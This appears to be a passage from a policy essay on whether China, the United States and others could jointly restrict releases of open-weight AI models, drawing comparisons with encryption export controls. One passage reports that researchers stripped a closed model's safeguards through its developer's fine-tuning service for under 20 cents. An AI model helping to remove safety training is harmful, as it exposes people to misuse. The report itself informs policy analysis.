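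The comparison with AI is limited because a strong base model is much more expensive to make than encryption software. Bernstein needed a computer and some mathematics to write his program, while a strong base model requires thousands of chips and a staff that knows how to use them. Developers in 35 countries could make encryption products, but only a few countries have companies that publish strong base models. Although volunteers in Calgary could replace what an American company wasn't allowed to export, volunteers who pool their machines to train a model today end up years behind.

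Encryption software also stays useful for longer than AI models do. A foreign encryption product that was strong enough in 1999 didn't have to match a better American one the next year. The developer of a foreign AI model must keep spending to keep the replacement delay short, because a model that equals today's best will trail by next year.

Governments tried to coordinate on encryption. In December 1998 the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group that included the United States and Canada, agreed to control exports of mass-market encryption software with keys longer than 64 bits. They exempted software in the public domain, so OpenBSD could keep distributing its encryption code. A joint rule on AI models that exempted published weights would likewise leave open-weight releases unrestricted.

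### Why Beijing keeps releasing

China could slow the supply of open models more than any other country, but it has strong reasons not to. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) traces China's policy partly to a shortage of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors in May that China had 5 percent of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. On the tests above, the best Chinese models are only months behind, so he may have meant something other than test scores, or he may have been making a case for more money.

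Publishing weights gets foreign programmers to improve Chinese models at their own expense. It also lets Chinese chipmakers tune their hardware to the models directly, which makes it easier to do without Nvidia. And it wins customers who wouldn't send their data to a Chinese server. Li Zixuan, a director at Z.ai, said that Americans "just don't accept" the company's online service, so it had to publish to enter that market.

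The Chinese government also gains influence abroad. In Shanghai in July, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose main offer is better access to AI for developing countries. A ban on releases would undercut that offer. Cheung and Wang quote Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, who expects countries that adopt Chinese models to accept Chinese technical standards too, which he calls "using technology to carry rules".

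Some Chinese scholars want limits anyway. Huang Li has proposed a list of models that nobody may publish because they could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. In May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three levels of control, with simple registration for basic models, security reviews for the most advanced, and in principle no release for technology that bears on national security. The Ministry of Commerce discussed limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that the options went as far as barring public release.

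Some Chinese companies wouldn't object to a restriction. ByteDance already keeps its main models closed, and Alibaba has held back some of its strongest. An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing models changes little for China's security, since only the United States has enough computing power to threaten China with them, and American companies already have better ones. That may be right about a rival state, but it is less reassuring about criminals, who can do a lot of harm with a few rented servers.

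### Why Washington and others hesitate

American companies are pressing Washington hard to leave open models alone. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the July letter from Nvidia, Microsoft and others, compares open models to the open-source software of the 1980s, which now supports most of the internet and runs systems used by the US military. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that domestic rules penalising them would give other countries the lead in open models.

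Anthropic has the most obvious commercial interest in a ban, but its chief executive replied to the letter three days later that the company had never advocated one. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) wrote that banning Chinese models from American businesses wouldn't address his main fear, that authoritarian governments will build more powerful models than the United States has. That danger is the same whether or not they publish the weights. By September, according to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

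In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) wants the government to make safer American open models a national priority instead. Businesses might well switch to a safer model if it were good enough, but attackers would have no reason to and could keep using whichever model helped them most.

Open models let most other countries avoid depending on foreign companies. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding that only 30 countries have public cloud data centres with the chips AI needs, and an estimate that the United States has about three quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters. A country without those chips can't train a strong model, but it can download one and adapt it to its own language and laws. After the June order, governments that had been content to rent an American model had more reason to want their own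 copy.

Downloading another country's models has its own risks. Lawfare compares China's open models to the cheap telephone networks that Chinese companies built in poorer countries twenty years ago. Ethiopia came to depend on its network and spent years regaining some bargaining power, which it managed only with the help of a second Chinese supplier. Model weights are safer than a network because nobody can switch them off once a country has downloaded them. But the country still depends on the developer for the next version, which Beijing could decide not to allow.

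These countries would probably refuse to join a ban. Their refusal matters less than one might expect from their number, because a country that can't train a strong base model can't shorten the replacement delay, though it can still host copies of models that others have published.

### What an agreement would take

Countries A and B might each expect a release to bring $1 billion in business and influence, and value each month of delay at $50 million. If A restricts alone, it gives up $1 billion for a seven-month delay worth $350 million to it. If both restrict, A still gives up $1 billion, but the delay is forty months, worth $2 billion. B's decision adds 33 months, worth $1.65 billion, only if A has already restricted. Each country would therefore be glad to restrict alongside the other, but not alone.

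At $20 million a month, the joint rule would be worth only $800 million to each country, and neither would want it. An agreement is therefore possible only if both governments think open models are dangerous enough, and Beijing still says publicly that the benefits are larger. In practice, China would also give up more than the United States, because its companies publish most of the strongest open models while America's leading companies keep theirs closed.

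A release ban would be unusually easy to monitor because a country can't publish a model secretly, the way it can hide a training run. However, even the first violation would be permanent. If country B published a model after country A had held its own back for a year, A could retaliate by publishing too, but neither could take B's model off the internet.

The American and Chinese governments have so far acted separately. Their officials argued about distillation in Chengdu in July without reaching any firm commitment. APEC, the Asia-Pacific forum that includes both countries, issued its Chengdu Statement the same month, but APEC's commitments are voluntary and couldn't oblige either country to block a release. Three weeks after Trump received Xi at the White House on 24 September, China issued its own draft export controls, which would provide near-automatic licences for open releases. American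 law still exempts published weights.

### Could a few states close the supply?

Some argue that restriction is futile because the knowledge and the models have already spread too far. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* goes further and predicts that an American ban on open releases would backfire. Most governments, universities and start-ups can't afford to train their own models, so they would build on Chinese ones instead. Programmers would then have less reason to gather in the United States. If so, a release rule that failed to slow China would also reduce the agglomeration rent that keeps developers where Washington can regulate them.

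Gomes argues that restrictions push people towards channels nobody can monitor. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69 percent of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. He also cites an experiment in which researchers removed a closed model's safeguards through the developer's own fine-tuning service for less than 20 cents. He thinks governments should let weights circulate and build controls into the chips that run them, overseen by an international body similar to the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate.

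Gomes is right that a single country is unlikely to contain open models, and the measured gaps support him. But the fact that employees paste documents into a forbidden chatbot tells us little about what would happen if developers stopped publishing weights. A company that offers fine-tuning can also close the loophole or ban the customer, which the publisher of an open model can't do. The chip proposal would need at least as much international agreement as a release ban, and would take years to reach hardware already in use.

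R Street's *Model Panic* raises the question of whether limiting access to one provider controls a capability or only determines who can use it easily. The encryption controls only determined who could use encryption easily. Limits of that kind would help mainly against casual users, as would the removals MacCarthy proposes.

One argument for restricting supply is that there are few suppliers. Of the thirteen companies that had published strong base models by early December, twelve are Chinese or American. If China and the United States both stopped these companies from publishing, the public would have to wait for Mistral, South Korea's new developers, or a non-profit with enough donated chips outside both countries. If France and South Korea joined the restriction, the next suppliers would be pooled volunteer projects, which could produce a decent base model perhaps two or three years late.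 Four governments could therefore lengthen the delay from months to years, at least until a company elsewhere raised the money to compete.

CNAS describes China's October draft as a sign of a potential shift away from its long-standing support for open models, so the largest supplier of these models might at least consider restricting releases. Defenders could do a great deal with a two-year gap. AISI treats even the present gap of a few months as time for organisations to fix their systems before the same abilities reach people without safeguards.

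No agreement would affect weights that people already have. A joint ban in December 2026 would still leave everyone with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about as good at hacking as Mythos 5. The ban could only delay stronger models.
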